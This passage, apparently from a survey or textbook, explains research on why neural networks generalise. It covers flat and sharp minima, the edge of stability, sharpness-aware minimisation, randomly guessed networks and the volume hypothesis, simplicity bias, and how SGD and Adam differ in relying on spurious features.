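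In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection, which a single ReLU neuron can illustrate. Let the output be v·ReLU(u·x), and let the only training example have input 1 and target 1. For positive u, the loss is ½(uv − 1)², so every pair with uv = 1 fits perfectly. At such a point, the Hessian's eigenvalues are u² + v² and 0.

| u | v | Function | Sharpness |
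|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(x) | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | ReLU(x) | 100.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | ReLU(x) | 10,000.0001 |

All three networks give the same output on every possible input, so they generalise equally well. Dinh and colleagues prove that the same rescaling can make almost any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer as sharp as we like. Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. For example, the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low is infinite for every minimum, provided neither layer's weights are all zero.

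Keskar and colleagues' score allows larger changes to larger weights, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. With u = v = 1, the allowed changes raise the loss to about 0.000008. With u = 100 and v = 0.01, they raise it to about 0.005, roughly 650 times as much, because the 1 in |w| + 1 allows a large change to v relative to its size.

The rescaling proves that sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalises, but sharpness and test error may still go together among the networks that training produces. Gradient descent with small steps keeps u² − v² constant, so a run that starts with two small weights of similar size ends near (1, 1), not near (100, 0.01). *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) defends flatness on these grounds, treating the rescaled networks as pathological and citing a large study by Jiang and colleagues in which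 measures of sharpness predicted generalisation best out of more than 40 candidates.

### Matching SGD without random batches

If the noise of small batches were essential, a network trained on the whole data set at every step should do worse, however carefully researchers tuned it. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They added one change after another to full-batch training until it matched SGD:

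| Training | Steps | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| + longer training, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| + gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| + gradient penalty, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| + smaller blocks for the penalty | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, here 0.25, which prevents very large steps. By this stage, the training loss was similar to SGD's. Most of the original 20-point gap therefore arose because full-batch training did not fit the data properly in so few steps. Only about the last two points concern the choice between equally good fits.

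To close the remaining gap, the researchers divided the training set into fixed blocks and added a penalty to the loss:

(η/4) · average over blocks of ‖∇L(block)‖²

Earlier theory had shown that SGD behaves approximately as if its loss contained this term, so the penalty makes an implicit bias explicit. The penalty favours solutions where each block has a small gradient, not just those where the gradients of different blocks cancel. Adding it to ordinary SGD had no significant effect, as we would expect if SGD already has this bias.

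These runs still used random crops and mirrored pictures. In a further test, Geiping and colleagues created ten altered versions of each picture in advance and kept them fixed, so full-batch training had no randomness after the start. It reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged data set.

Random batches are therefore not necessary for good generalisation on CIFAR-10. Small batches are still relevant, because the penalty needs a separate gradient for each block and worked slightly better with blocks of 32 pictures than with blocks of 128. The results are also consistent with the idea that flat minima generalise better. In the researchers' plots, the loss around the final full-batch solution was about as flat as around the SGD solution, and much flatter than before the changes. However, simply adding random noise to the full-batch gradient gave at most 79.25% accuracy.

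### The edge of stability

Even without batch noise, the step size limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. On the parabola L = ½aw², the gradient is aw, so each step multiplies w by 1 − ηa. The weight approaches the minimum only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means

a < 2/η

With a step size of 0.1, the threshold is 20. For a = 15 the factor is −0.5, so w jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer to it. For a = 25 the factor is −1.5, and a weight that starts at 0.01 reaches about 0.58 after ten steps and keeps moving away. With many weights, the same condition applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, and the sharpest direction becomes unstable first.

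Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that the sharpness kept rising until it reached this threshold, 2/η, and then stayed at or just above it. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run. They call this regime the edge of stability and observed it in convolutional networks, a small transformer and several other architectures. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again, from 200 towards 300.

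Gradient descent can avoid this regime, but training is then very slow. In one VGG network (an older convolutional design) trained on CIFAR-10 with almost infinitely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay stable throughout, ordinary gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, for which the stability threshold is a sharpness of 12.5, it finished in 329 steps. The step size can therefore change the sharpness during training by a factor of more than 100.

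The weights start to oscillate as they would on a parabola, but they don't diverge, because the curvature of a real loss surface varies and the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. In a valley with the loss L = ½·s(y)·x², x is the position across the valley, y is the position along it, and s(y) is the curvature at that point. The slope along y is ½x²·s′(y). Since x² is positive on both sides of the valley, every step moves y towards lower curvature, and the push grows with the square of the oscillation's size. Once s(y) has fallen below 2/η, the oscillation dies down.

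The ReLU neuron from before shows this correction. With a step size of 0.1, the minimum at u = 5, v = 0.2 has a sharpness of 25.04, above the threshold of 20. If training starts slightly off it, at v = 0.21, the error changes sign at every step and grows until the loss exceeds 8. Then u begins to shrink noticeably, and after about 20 steps the weights settle near u = 3.57, v = 0.28, where the sharpness is about 12.8. The network still computes ReLU(x), as it did at the first minimum, so the large step size has roughly halved the sharpness without changing how the network generalises.

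Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned the mechanism into a quantitative theory by averaging out the oscillations. If S is the sharpness and σ² the average squared size of the oscillation, the averaged weights follow

dw/dt = −η·(∇L + ½σ²·∇S)

The second term is an implicit penalty on sharpness. Its strength σ² must take the one value that exactly cancels the tendency of the sharpness to rise, which holds the sharpness at 2/η. The researchers derived the equation informally and checked it against real training runs. For a small vision transformer, the predicted path stayed close to the actual weights, while the path of gradient descent with infinitely small steps moved further and further away. They extended the theory to several oscillating directions and to RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp also drifts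 towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps.

These results are for full-batch training. Under SGD, the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value, although larger steps and smaller batches both keep it lower. In full-batch training, the standard form of momentum with a coefficient of 0.9 raises the threshold from 2/η to 3.8/η, which permits sharper minima. Momentum is therefore unlikely to have repaired the networks of Liu and colleagues by limiting sharpness more tightly, though the exact threshold doesn't apply to their small batches. It is still unclear why sharpness tends to rise during training. The 2021 paper doesn't claim that sharpness affects generalisation.

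### Whether flatter networks do better on new data

A fair test of flatness needs a measure that rescaling doesn't affect. Adaptive sharpness limits the change to each weight to a fixed proportion of its size. In the ReLU neuron, raising both weights by 1% raises uv by 2.01% whatever their sizes, so (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) have equal adaptive sharpness. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) applied several versions of this measure to hundreds of networks. It reported the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is 1 if sharper networks always have a higher test error and −1 if they always have a lower one.

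The results gave little support to the idea that flatter minima generalize better. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, depending on the version of the sharpness measure. The researchers then trained 200 small ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Sharpness predicted test error among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation. Across all the ResNets, however, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68.

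This also helps to explain the earlier positive results. Sharpness is closely tied to the learning rate, with higher rates giving flatter networks, so when a higher rate also improves a network, flatter networks will seem to generalise better. Many of the earlier studies varied the learning rate, the batch size or other settings that have a similar effect, and most used small data sets such as CIFAR-10.

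The relationship between flatness and accuracy can reverse under distribution shift, where the new data differ in kind from the training data. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 72 versions of CLIP, an image model with very broad initial training, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness hardly predicted accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but the flatter models consistently did worse on sketches, artworks and unusually difficult photographs. The learning rate is again the likely reason. A high rate led to flatter solutions but also changed more of the features that CLIP had learned from its much larger original data set, and those features made it robust.

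The best measure of sharpness also depends on the task, as a simple linear model shows. Suppose each weight of the model is a product of two trained numbers, and the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled. With a suitable scaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute weights, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute weight. The weights (3, 0) are flatter than (2, 2) by average sharpness but sharper by worst-case sharpness. Average sharpness is useful if only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness is useful if all of them matter about equally. For an image classifier, nobody knows in advance which measure suits the data.

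Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, argue that some functions need sharper minima than others. In their artificial classification tasks, a tighter boundary between the classes could increase sharpness even when the network made no errors on new data. In larger experiments, weight decay and data augmentation often led to sharper minima, sometimes together with better accuracy and robustness. On this view, high sharpness can mean that a network has learned a more precise function rather than memorised its training data.

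### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Some optimisers search for flat minima on purpose. The best known is sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. Instead of the loss at the current weights, it tries to lower the highest loss within a small distance ρ of them. Each step requires two gradients:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρ·g/‖g‖.
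3. Compute the gradient there, return to w, and use this second gradient for the step.

In a sharp valley, the loss and its gradient are both much larger a short way uphill, so the steps tend to lead out of the valley. Each step takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary gradient step.

SAM has improved accuracy in several settings, including small image data sets and vision transformers on ImageNet, and its supporters count this as evidence that flat minima generalise better. But an optimiser designed to reduce sharpness can help for other reasons. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found that SAM, too, often ended in sharper minima than training without it. Andriushchenko and colleagues point to earlier work in which SAM's success depended on computing the uphill step from only a few training examples at a time, which would be odd if the benefit came from the flatness of the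 whole training loss. SAM also brought no significant gain when Geiping and colleagues tried it in full-batch training.

There is much less evidence for language models. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. The correlation between sharpness and test error never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where the error ranged from 45% to 95%. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) develops a method for finding flat minima when fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only small low-rank additions to the weight matrices. It notes that researchers had barely examined whether flatness correlates with generalisation in this setting.

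*Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies SAM to reinforcement learning where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. This training can narrow the range of answers a model gives, which is called distribution sharpening, and the paper reports that SAM reduces this effect. ("Sharpening" here refers to the model's outputs, not its loss surface.) Even if this benefit holds up, flatness may not be the cause, because SAM has also helped image classifiers that ended in sharper minima.

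## Networks found by random guessing: what the architecture contributes

Full-batch training can match SGD on image classifiers, so the noise of small batches isn't essential for generalisation. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did without gradients too. They drew weights at random until a network fit its training images, and reported that such networks classified new images about as well as networks trained with SGD. If so, most of the inductive bias must come from the architecture. Later experiments confirmed that guessed networks generalise, but networks trained with gradients did clearly better.

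### Drawing weights until the network fits

Chiang and colleagues call their procedure guess and check. It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, runs the network on the training pictures, and keeps the network only if it classifies all of them correctly. Otherwise it discards all the weights and draws new ones, so failed guesses have no effect on later ones.

The training sets had between 2 and 32 pictures from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. Chiang and colleagues point out that a network of this size can classify all the training pictures correctly and still get 10,000 test pictures wrong. Yet the networks found by random guessing generalised much better than linear models.

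The comparison with SGD depends on how we group the networks. Doubling the weights of a network that fits the data lowers its loss without changing its predictions, so the researchers rescaled each layer to a fixed size before computing the loss. They then compared guessed and trained networks with similar losses and found similar accuracies. They acknowledged that SGD would look much better without this grouping, because most guessed networks have higher losses. But a low loss after rescaling means that the network separates the classes well relative to the size of its weights, which is similar to having a large margin. Comparing only networks with similar losses therefore can't show any advantage that SGD gains by finding larger margins.

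Chiang and colleagues explain their results with the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalise well fill much more of weight space than those that generalise badly, so almost any method that fits the training data perfectly will find one that generalises well. On larger training sets, they also tried pattern search, which changes one weight at a time and uses no gradient. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but they noted that this doesn't directly support the hypothesis. Pattern search doesn't sample weight space evenly, so it could have a bias of its own.

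### Unequal volume in a network with four weights

A very small network shows how random weights can favour some functions over others. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons. One neuron switches on if a·x₁ + b·x₂ is positive, the other if c·x₁ + d·x₂ is positive. The network outputs 1 if at least one neuron is on and 0 otherwise. If each of the four weights can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 settings. The output on (0, 0) is always 0, so the outputs on the other three input pairs identify the function.

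| Function | Output on (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | Number of settings |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ | 1, 1, 1 | 23 |
| Always 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 16 |
| x₁ | 1, 0, 1 | 11 |
| x₂ | 0, 1, 1 | 11 |
| x₁ and not x₂ | 1, 0, 0 | 9 |
| x₂ and not x₁ | 0, 1, 0 | 9 |
| Exactly one of the two | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Both x₁ and x₂ | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Of the 23 settings that compute "x₁ or x₂", 17 include a neuron with weights (1, 1), which computes the function whatever the other neuron does. The other six need both neurons. "Exactly one of the two" requires one neuron with weights (1, −1) and one with (−1, 1), in either order. No setting computes "both", because a neuron that is on for (1, 1) must have a positive weight and is then also on for (1, 0) or (0, 1).

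Suppose the training data are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1. Only 25 settings fit, and 23 of them compute "x₁ or x₂". Guess and check therefore outputs 1 on the unseen input (1, 1) with probability 92%, although two functions fit the data and nothing in the data favours either. (Arguments that count the possible goals of a trained system face the same choice between counting functions and counting weights.)

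Whether this counts as good generalisation depends on the target function. If that function is "exactly one of the two", guessing is wrong 92% of the time. A large volume helps only if the functions that fill it resemble the ones we want to learn.

### A fairer start for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that Chiang and colleagues had given SGD a bad start. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 MNIST pictures of the digits 0 and 7, and also collected guessed networks that fitted the same pictures:

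| Method | Average accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for this network. In a five-layer ReLU network without biases, making every weight ten times larger makes the output 100,000 times larger. Once a network with such large weights classifies its training pictures correctly, the loss and the gradient are almost zero, so SGD stops improving while the margin is still small. Standard starting weights, which are smaller in layers with more inputs, avoid this problem. The scale of the weights doesn't affect random guessing, because it doesn't change which class has the higher score.

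Both the architecture and the optimiser contribute to this result. Guessing misclassifies 17.2% of new pictures, compared with 50% by chance, so it achieves a large part of the possible improvement without an optimiser. SGD with a standard start misclassifies only 3.7%. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted every training picture, but further training almost always improved their accuracy on new ones.

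They then varied the size of the network to separate the architecture's influence from the optimiser's. If changing the size affects guessed and trained networks in the same way, the effect must come from the architecture, and if it affects only the trained ones, it comes from the optimiser. They tested LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet on up to 32 images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10. For every size, they collected 100 guessed and 100 trained networks that fit the images perfectly.

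Greater width improved the networks trained by SGD but made little difference to the guessed ones. It also did not change the probability that a random network fits the data. Pascanu and colleagues suggest why width would help only gradient descent. A larger network has more minima, so one is likely to be close to the starting point. Gradient descent stops there, so small starting weights lead to small final weights. A method that jumps around weight space does not benefit from having a minimum nearby.

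Extra depth made guessed networks worse, and it either hurt trained networks or didn't help them, so Peleg and Hein attribute this effect to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better when there is plenty of data.

In 2021, Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with random sampling and concluded that SGD behaves almost like a Bayesian sampler. This means that the probability of SGD finding a particular function is close to the share of weight settings computing that function, among all settings that fit the training data perfectly. A trainable version of the four-weight network would then learn "x₁ or x₂" in about 92% of runs. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind this conclusion requires infinitely wide networks. In their own experiments with small training sets, SGD and random sampling reached very different accuracies,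 which contradicts the conclusion for such sets.

### Why guessing works only on tiny training sets

A function that labels pictures by tossing a coin fits n pictures of two classes with probability 1/2ⁿ. It would take about 65,000 guesses on average to fit 16 pictures, and 4.3 billion to fit 32. At a million guesses per second, fitting 60 pictures would take more than 36,000 years. With ten classes, the probability falls to 1/10ⁿ.

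Random networks can do better than coin tosses, because the networks that fit the first pictures are more likely than chance to get the next one right. If they do so 82.8% of the time, an extra picture multiplies the number of guesses needed by only about 1.2. But these factors compound, so even at 97% accuracy, another 10,000 pictures would multiply the number of guesses by about 10¹³². This rules out a direct test on ordinary image data sets, let alone on the text used to train language models.

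### Estimating volumes without guessing

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from statistical physics to reach 600 pictures in ten classes. They studied networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1, so the volume of a set of solutions is simply the number of settings in it. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy:

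1. Start with equal estimates for all combinations.
2. Propose flipping a few weights, and compute the two accuracies of the new setting.
3. Always accept the change if the new combination has a lower estimated count than the current one. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the current estimate divided by the new one.
4. Raise the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands, which discourages further visits.
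5. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, repeat with smaller adjustments.

Without corrections, the walk would spend almost all its time among common combinations. The corrections needed to make it visit every combination equally often therefore show how common each one is. Even with this method, the longest run took 645 hours.

The table gives results for the smallest of three architectures. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among perfect fits, and "trained" is the result of full-batch training with a version of Adam adapted to binary weights.

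| Training pictures | MNIST, random | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

(Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST.)

The gap on MNIST falls from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5, and most other comparisons show a similar decline. Pakman and colleagues use this to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets. Yang and colleagues estimated volumes by simulating the weights as a physical system, and found that in many tasks the most common solutions matched or outperformed carefully tuned SGD.

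However, a gap in percentage points tends to shrink when both accuracies approach 100%. If we compare error rates instead, random solutions on MNIST make 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 pictures and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. So the claim that training loses its advantage as the data grow depends partly on the measure. The accuracy gap was still at least 5.4 percentage points in every comparison. These results may not carry over to networks with continuous weights.

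For ordinary trained networks, researchers can estimate the volume around a solution that gradient descent has found. This volume is related to flatness but is much more sensitive to the number of weights. If one solution tolerates changes twice as large as another in each of N directions, its volume is 2ᴺ times as large. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found smaller volumes around networks trained to fit the training data but fail on new data. This result is consistent with the volume hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether a typical random fit is as good as one found by ordinary training.

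The amount of data also changes which solutions have large volumes. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) argue in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that training on a small data set misses better solutions because they occupy little volume when few examples constrain the weights. Extra examples shrink the volume of the poor solutions much more than that of the better ones. The remaining solutions can be sharp and still generalise better than the flatter ones found with less data.

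### How a simple explanation gains volume

When one neuron in the four-weight network can compute a function by itself, the other neuron's weights are partly or completely free, so many weight settings give that function. The same counting argument applies to large networks. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) builds on work by Buzaglo and colleagues to prove that randomly guessed networks that fit the training data perfectly will generalise when a much smaller network could have produced the data.

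Suppose the small network has w neurons per layer and the large one has W neurons in each of D layers. To embed the small network in the large one, we must fix the incoming weights of w neurons per layer, about w·W·D weights in all. The other neurons' incoming weights are free, because the small network doesn't depend on their outputs. If each fixed weight must lie in an interval covering 1/q of its range, these good solutions fill at least about q^(−wWD) of weight space.

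Now take a network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new inputs. It fits n independent training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). On average, then, networks this bad that still fit the data fill less than exp(−εn) of weight space. The good solutions outweigh them once

ε > w·W·D·log q / n

so a random perfect fit probably has an error rate of roughly this size or less. With W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, the product w·W·D is 100,000, while the network has about ten million weights. What matters is mainly the size of the small network that explains the data, although the bound still gets worse as the large network grows.

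If weights can take only a few values, such as −1, 0 and 1, some settings disconnect the unused neurons completely. With continuous weights, the settings that contain exact zeros have zero volume, so Madhow and Wang had to show that the small network still works when every weight changes slightly. Deep networks can amplify these changes, so log q grows with the small network's depth.

The guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. If the small network has three layers, the inputs are 784 pixel values between −1 and 1, the weights also lie between −1 and 1, and outputs must be accurate to 0.01, the general formula for log q gives about 93. The bound is then uninformative unless there are more than nine million examples, and a further constant that grows with the number of pixels raises this figure. The theorem also allows for wrong labels, but if a fixed fraction of labels is wrong, the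 error bound is roughly that fraction times W. For W = 1,000, the bound is useful only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. The result explains how volume can favour good solutions, but it doesn't show that this happens in ordinary networks.

Guessing can provably fail at matrix completion. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check gets worse as the factors get wider but better as their number grows. When the factors are wide, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and different entries become almost independent, so the known entries give little information about the missing ones. Multiplying more random matrices makes the singular values more unequal, which brings the product closer to low rank. Peleg and Hein found the opposite effect of depth in image classifiers, so neither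 result describes neural networks in general.

### Why random networks tend to be smooth

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of the functions that untrained networks compute with different activation functions. They argue that "loss landscapes" is a misleading name for what Chiang and colleagues found, because the bias comes from how weights translate into functions. The guess-and-check result held with squared error in place of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, but not with an architecture designed to have no such bias.

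The activation function determines how the size of the weights affects the network's output. In a ReLU network without biases, larger weights only scale up the output, whereas a neuron that outputs sin(wx) oscillates ten times as fast when w is ten times larger. A sine network with large random weights is therefore a more complicated function than a ReLU network, which stays comparatively smooth.

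We can calculate this preference for a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ·ReLU(x − tⱼ)

Suppose the kinks tⱼ are fixed and evenly spaced, and only the output weights aⱼ vary, where each aⱼ is the change in slope at one kink. A wave sin(kx) has curvature proportional to k², so doubling its frequency requires output weights four times as large for a wave of the same height. If we draw the output weights at random, high-frequency waves are correspondingly weak.

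Gradient descent strengthens the bias toward low frequencies. Changing one output weight changes the output along a whole ramp, where the positive and negative errors from a fast wave mostly cancel. Doubling the frequency therefore also divides the gradient by four. The weights have to change four times as much at a quarter of the speed, so the network takes 16 times as long to learn the faster wave, apart from effects at the ends of the interval. In 2019, Rahaman and colleagues reported that deep ReLU networks trained on sums of sine waves also fitted the low frequencies first. This tendency is called frequency bias or spectral bias.

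### Shared weights and attention

Convolutional networks have a different built-in bias, because their layers apply the same small filter at every position in a picture. In the networks of Pakman and colleagues, the first layer has six filters of 3 × 3 pixels, or 54 weights. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would need about 3.7 million.

A problem with two input positions shows how weight sharing affects a model's output on new inputs. The only training example has input (1, 0), meaning that a pattern appears in the first position, and target 1. Both models below start with their weights at zero and train by gradient descent on the squared error.

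| Model | Trained weights | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared weight, w·(x₁ + x₂) | w = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shared model recognises the pattern in a position where it never appeared during training. The separate model can't learn to do this from more training on the same example, because the gradient for w₂ is always zero. Random guessing doesn't help either, since w₂ could then have any value. But the shared model can't fit both cases if the correct output on (0, 1) is 0.

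Attention makes it easy for a transformer to look up an item by its content. Suppose a text contains two items, key A with value 1 and key B with value 5, and the network has to return the value for B. Attention compares the query with each key and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a match scores 4 and a mismatch scores 0, B gets a weight of 0.98 and the output is 4.93. Swapping the two items doesn't change the output. A layer with a fixed weight for each position could learn to read the second item, but after the swap it would return 1 instead of 5.

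Attention can learn functions that don't depend on position because it uses the same query and key matrices at every position. A transformer usually receives information about word order as well, so it can also learn functions that depend on position.

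## Images with two clues: how SGD, Adam and Muon learn different features

Many training sets contain more than one clue to the correct label. A photograph of a waterbird usually shows water as well as a bird, so a classifier can get most of these photographs right by using either. The architecture makes some clues easier to learn than others, but the optimiser also affects which ones the network uses. In several experiments, networks trained with SGD relied mainly on the easiest clue to learn, while those trained with Adam or Muon made more use of the others. Whether this helps depends on which clue is reliable.

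### An easy clue that crowds out a hard one

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, placed handwritten digits from MNIST above vehicles from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class showed a zero above a car, and every image in the other showed a one above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The digits are much easier to tell apart, but a network trained on the vehicles alone still reached 95.4% accuracy.

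To find out which half a trained network used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. They scored the results on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. All four convolutional networks still scored 1.00 with random vehicles, but only 0.50 to 0.52 with random digits. The networks had learned to classify the digits and made no measurable use of the vehicles.

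The researchers also built artificial data in which they could measure simplicity exactly, by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs. One of the 50 input features was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated them. In each of the other 49 features, the classes alternated across five bands, so separating them took four cuts. Any one feature was enough to determine the label, but the networks used only the single-cut feature. When the researchers removed it, the same networks learned the banded features and reached 100% accuracy.

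This simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even on new data of the same kind. In another version, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other features, now with seven bands, allowed 100%. Even with the best of 180 combinations of SGD settings, each network reached only 94% to 95% test accuracy. Training accuracy was at least 98%, so the networks had memorised many of the exceptions to the simple feature instead of learning the better features. Combining several networks didn't help in a similar test, because they all made the same mistakes.

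### Why the second clue stays unlearned

A simplified version of the banded data shows why the second feature develops slowly. Let x₁ be 1 for plus examples and −1 for minus examples. Let x₂ be 0 for minus examples and either 1 or −1, with equal probability, for plus examples. At the start of training, each hidden neuron is on for about half of the examples, almost regardless of their class. The examples all push its first weight in the same direction, but their effects on its second weight nearly cancel because x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1 are equally common among the plus examples.

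Once the network has learned x₁, most examples have high scores and contribute little to the gradient. Shah and colleagues proved the effect for networks with one hidden layer and the hinge loss, whose gradient is zero once an example scores at least 1. With d input features, most of them noise, the weights on x₁ end up roughly √d times as large as those on x₂.

The result is consistent with the margin theorems for logistic regression, even though a classifier that used both features would have a larger margin. Those theorems describe what happens after extremely long training, but Shah and colleagues stopped training when the loss fell below 0.01. For deep networks, the theorems also guarantee only a stationary point.

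Earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias depended on data sets whose features were easy to define, so Morwani, Batra and colleagues gave a more general definition in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023). *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes their account, in which one-hidden-layer networks base their predictions on a low-dimensional projection of the input.

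### When the easy clue is spurious

A core feature determines the label everywhere, while a spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. For example, if most scans of ill patients in a training set come from one hospital, the mark that hospital's scanner leaves on its images is a spurious feature. A network that relies on it will do well on new scans from the same collection and badly on scans from elsewhere.

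In the joined images, a network that uses only the digits is right about half the time if we pair digits and vehicles at random, and almost never if we reverse the pairing. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what we wanted the network to learn. The training images fit the rule "zero or one" as well as the rule "car or truck", so nothing in them identifies the vehicle as the core feature. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features in real data tend to be simple, which would explain why networks so often rely on them.

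### Adam and the coloured patch

Vasudeva and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam relied less on the easy clue than those trained with SGD. In their first image experiment, a small network learned to distinguish the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2. Each training image had a coloured patch of 2 × 2 pixels in one corner, red for 0 and green for the others. The researchers then swapped the colours in the test images, so a network that used only the patch would get every one wrong. Accuracy on these images was 66.6% after training with SGD and 86% after training with Adam. The SGD network also gave the same answer as a linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, so the SGD network's decision boundary was closer to linear.

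They also used the joined MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, but with digits that matched the label in only 95% of the training images. The vehicles always matched. Digit and vehicle together define four groups of images, and the researchers reported accuracy on the group where each network did worst:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Joined images | 0.81% | 14.17% |
| Digit replaced by black | 1.66% | 20.63% |
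| Joined images, after retraining the last layer | 71.04% | 84.66% |

On the first test, both networks scored far below the 50% that guessing would give. A score near zero means the network followed the digit almost every time the digit and the vehicle disagreed. Adam's 14.17% is better but still too low to be useful in practice.

For the last row, the researchers froze the hidden layers and retrained only the output layer, using data in which all four groups were equally common. Because the output layer can only combine features that the hidden layers already compute, the SGD network's hidden layers must have contained useful information about the vehicles, although the original output layer made little use of it. Retraining corrected most of the failure, but the remaining gap of 13.6 percentage points suggests that Adam's hidden layers also represented the vehicles better. Some of the 71.04%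 could come from features that the architecture computes even with random weights, rather than from what SGD learned. Retraining also requires extra data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on four standard data sets, two of images and two of text. One contains landbirds and waterbirds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, and another contains online comments in which mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic". In an artificial task on strings of bits, the label followed a complicated rule based on eight bits, and a simple spurious feature usually agreed with the label. Test accuracy was 89.6% with SGD and 97.9% with Adam. These results go against the older view, supported by Wilson and colleagues' experiments, that SGD generalises better than Adam on images. Vasudeva and colleagues don't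 claim that Adam is better in general, since a preference for simple features can help on new data similar to the training data.

### How sign-like steps reach the weaker feature

Vasudeva and colleagues base their explanation on points with two coordinates. The plus examples form two clusters, centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the minus examples form one, centred at (−0.375, 0). All three clusters have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. The first coordinate alone is enough to classify about 99% of the points correctly, and the second helps with the rest.

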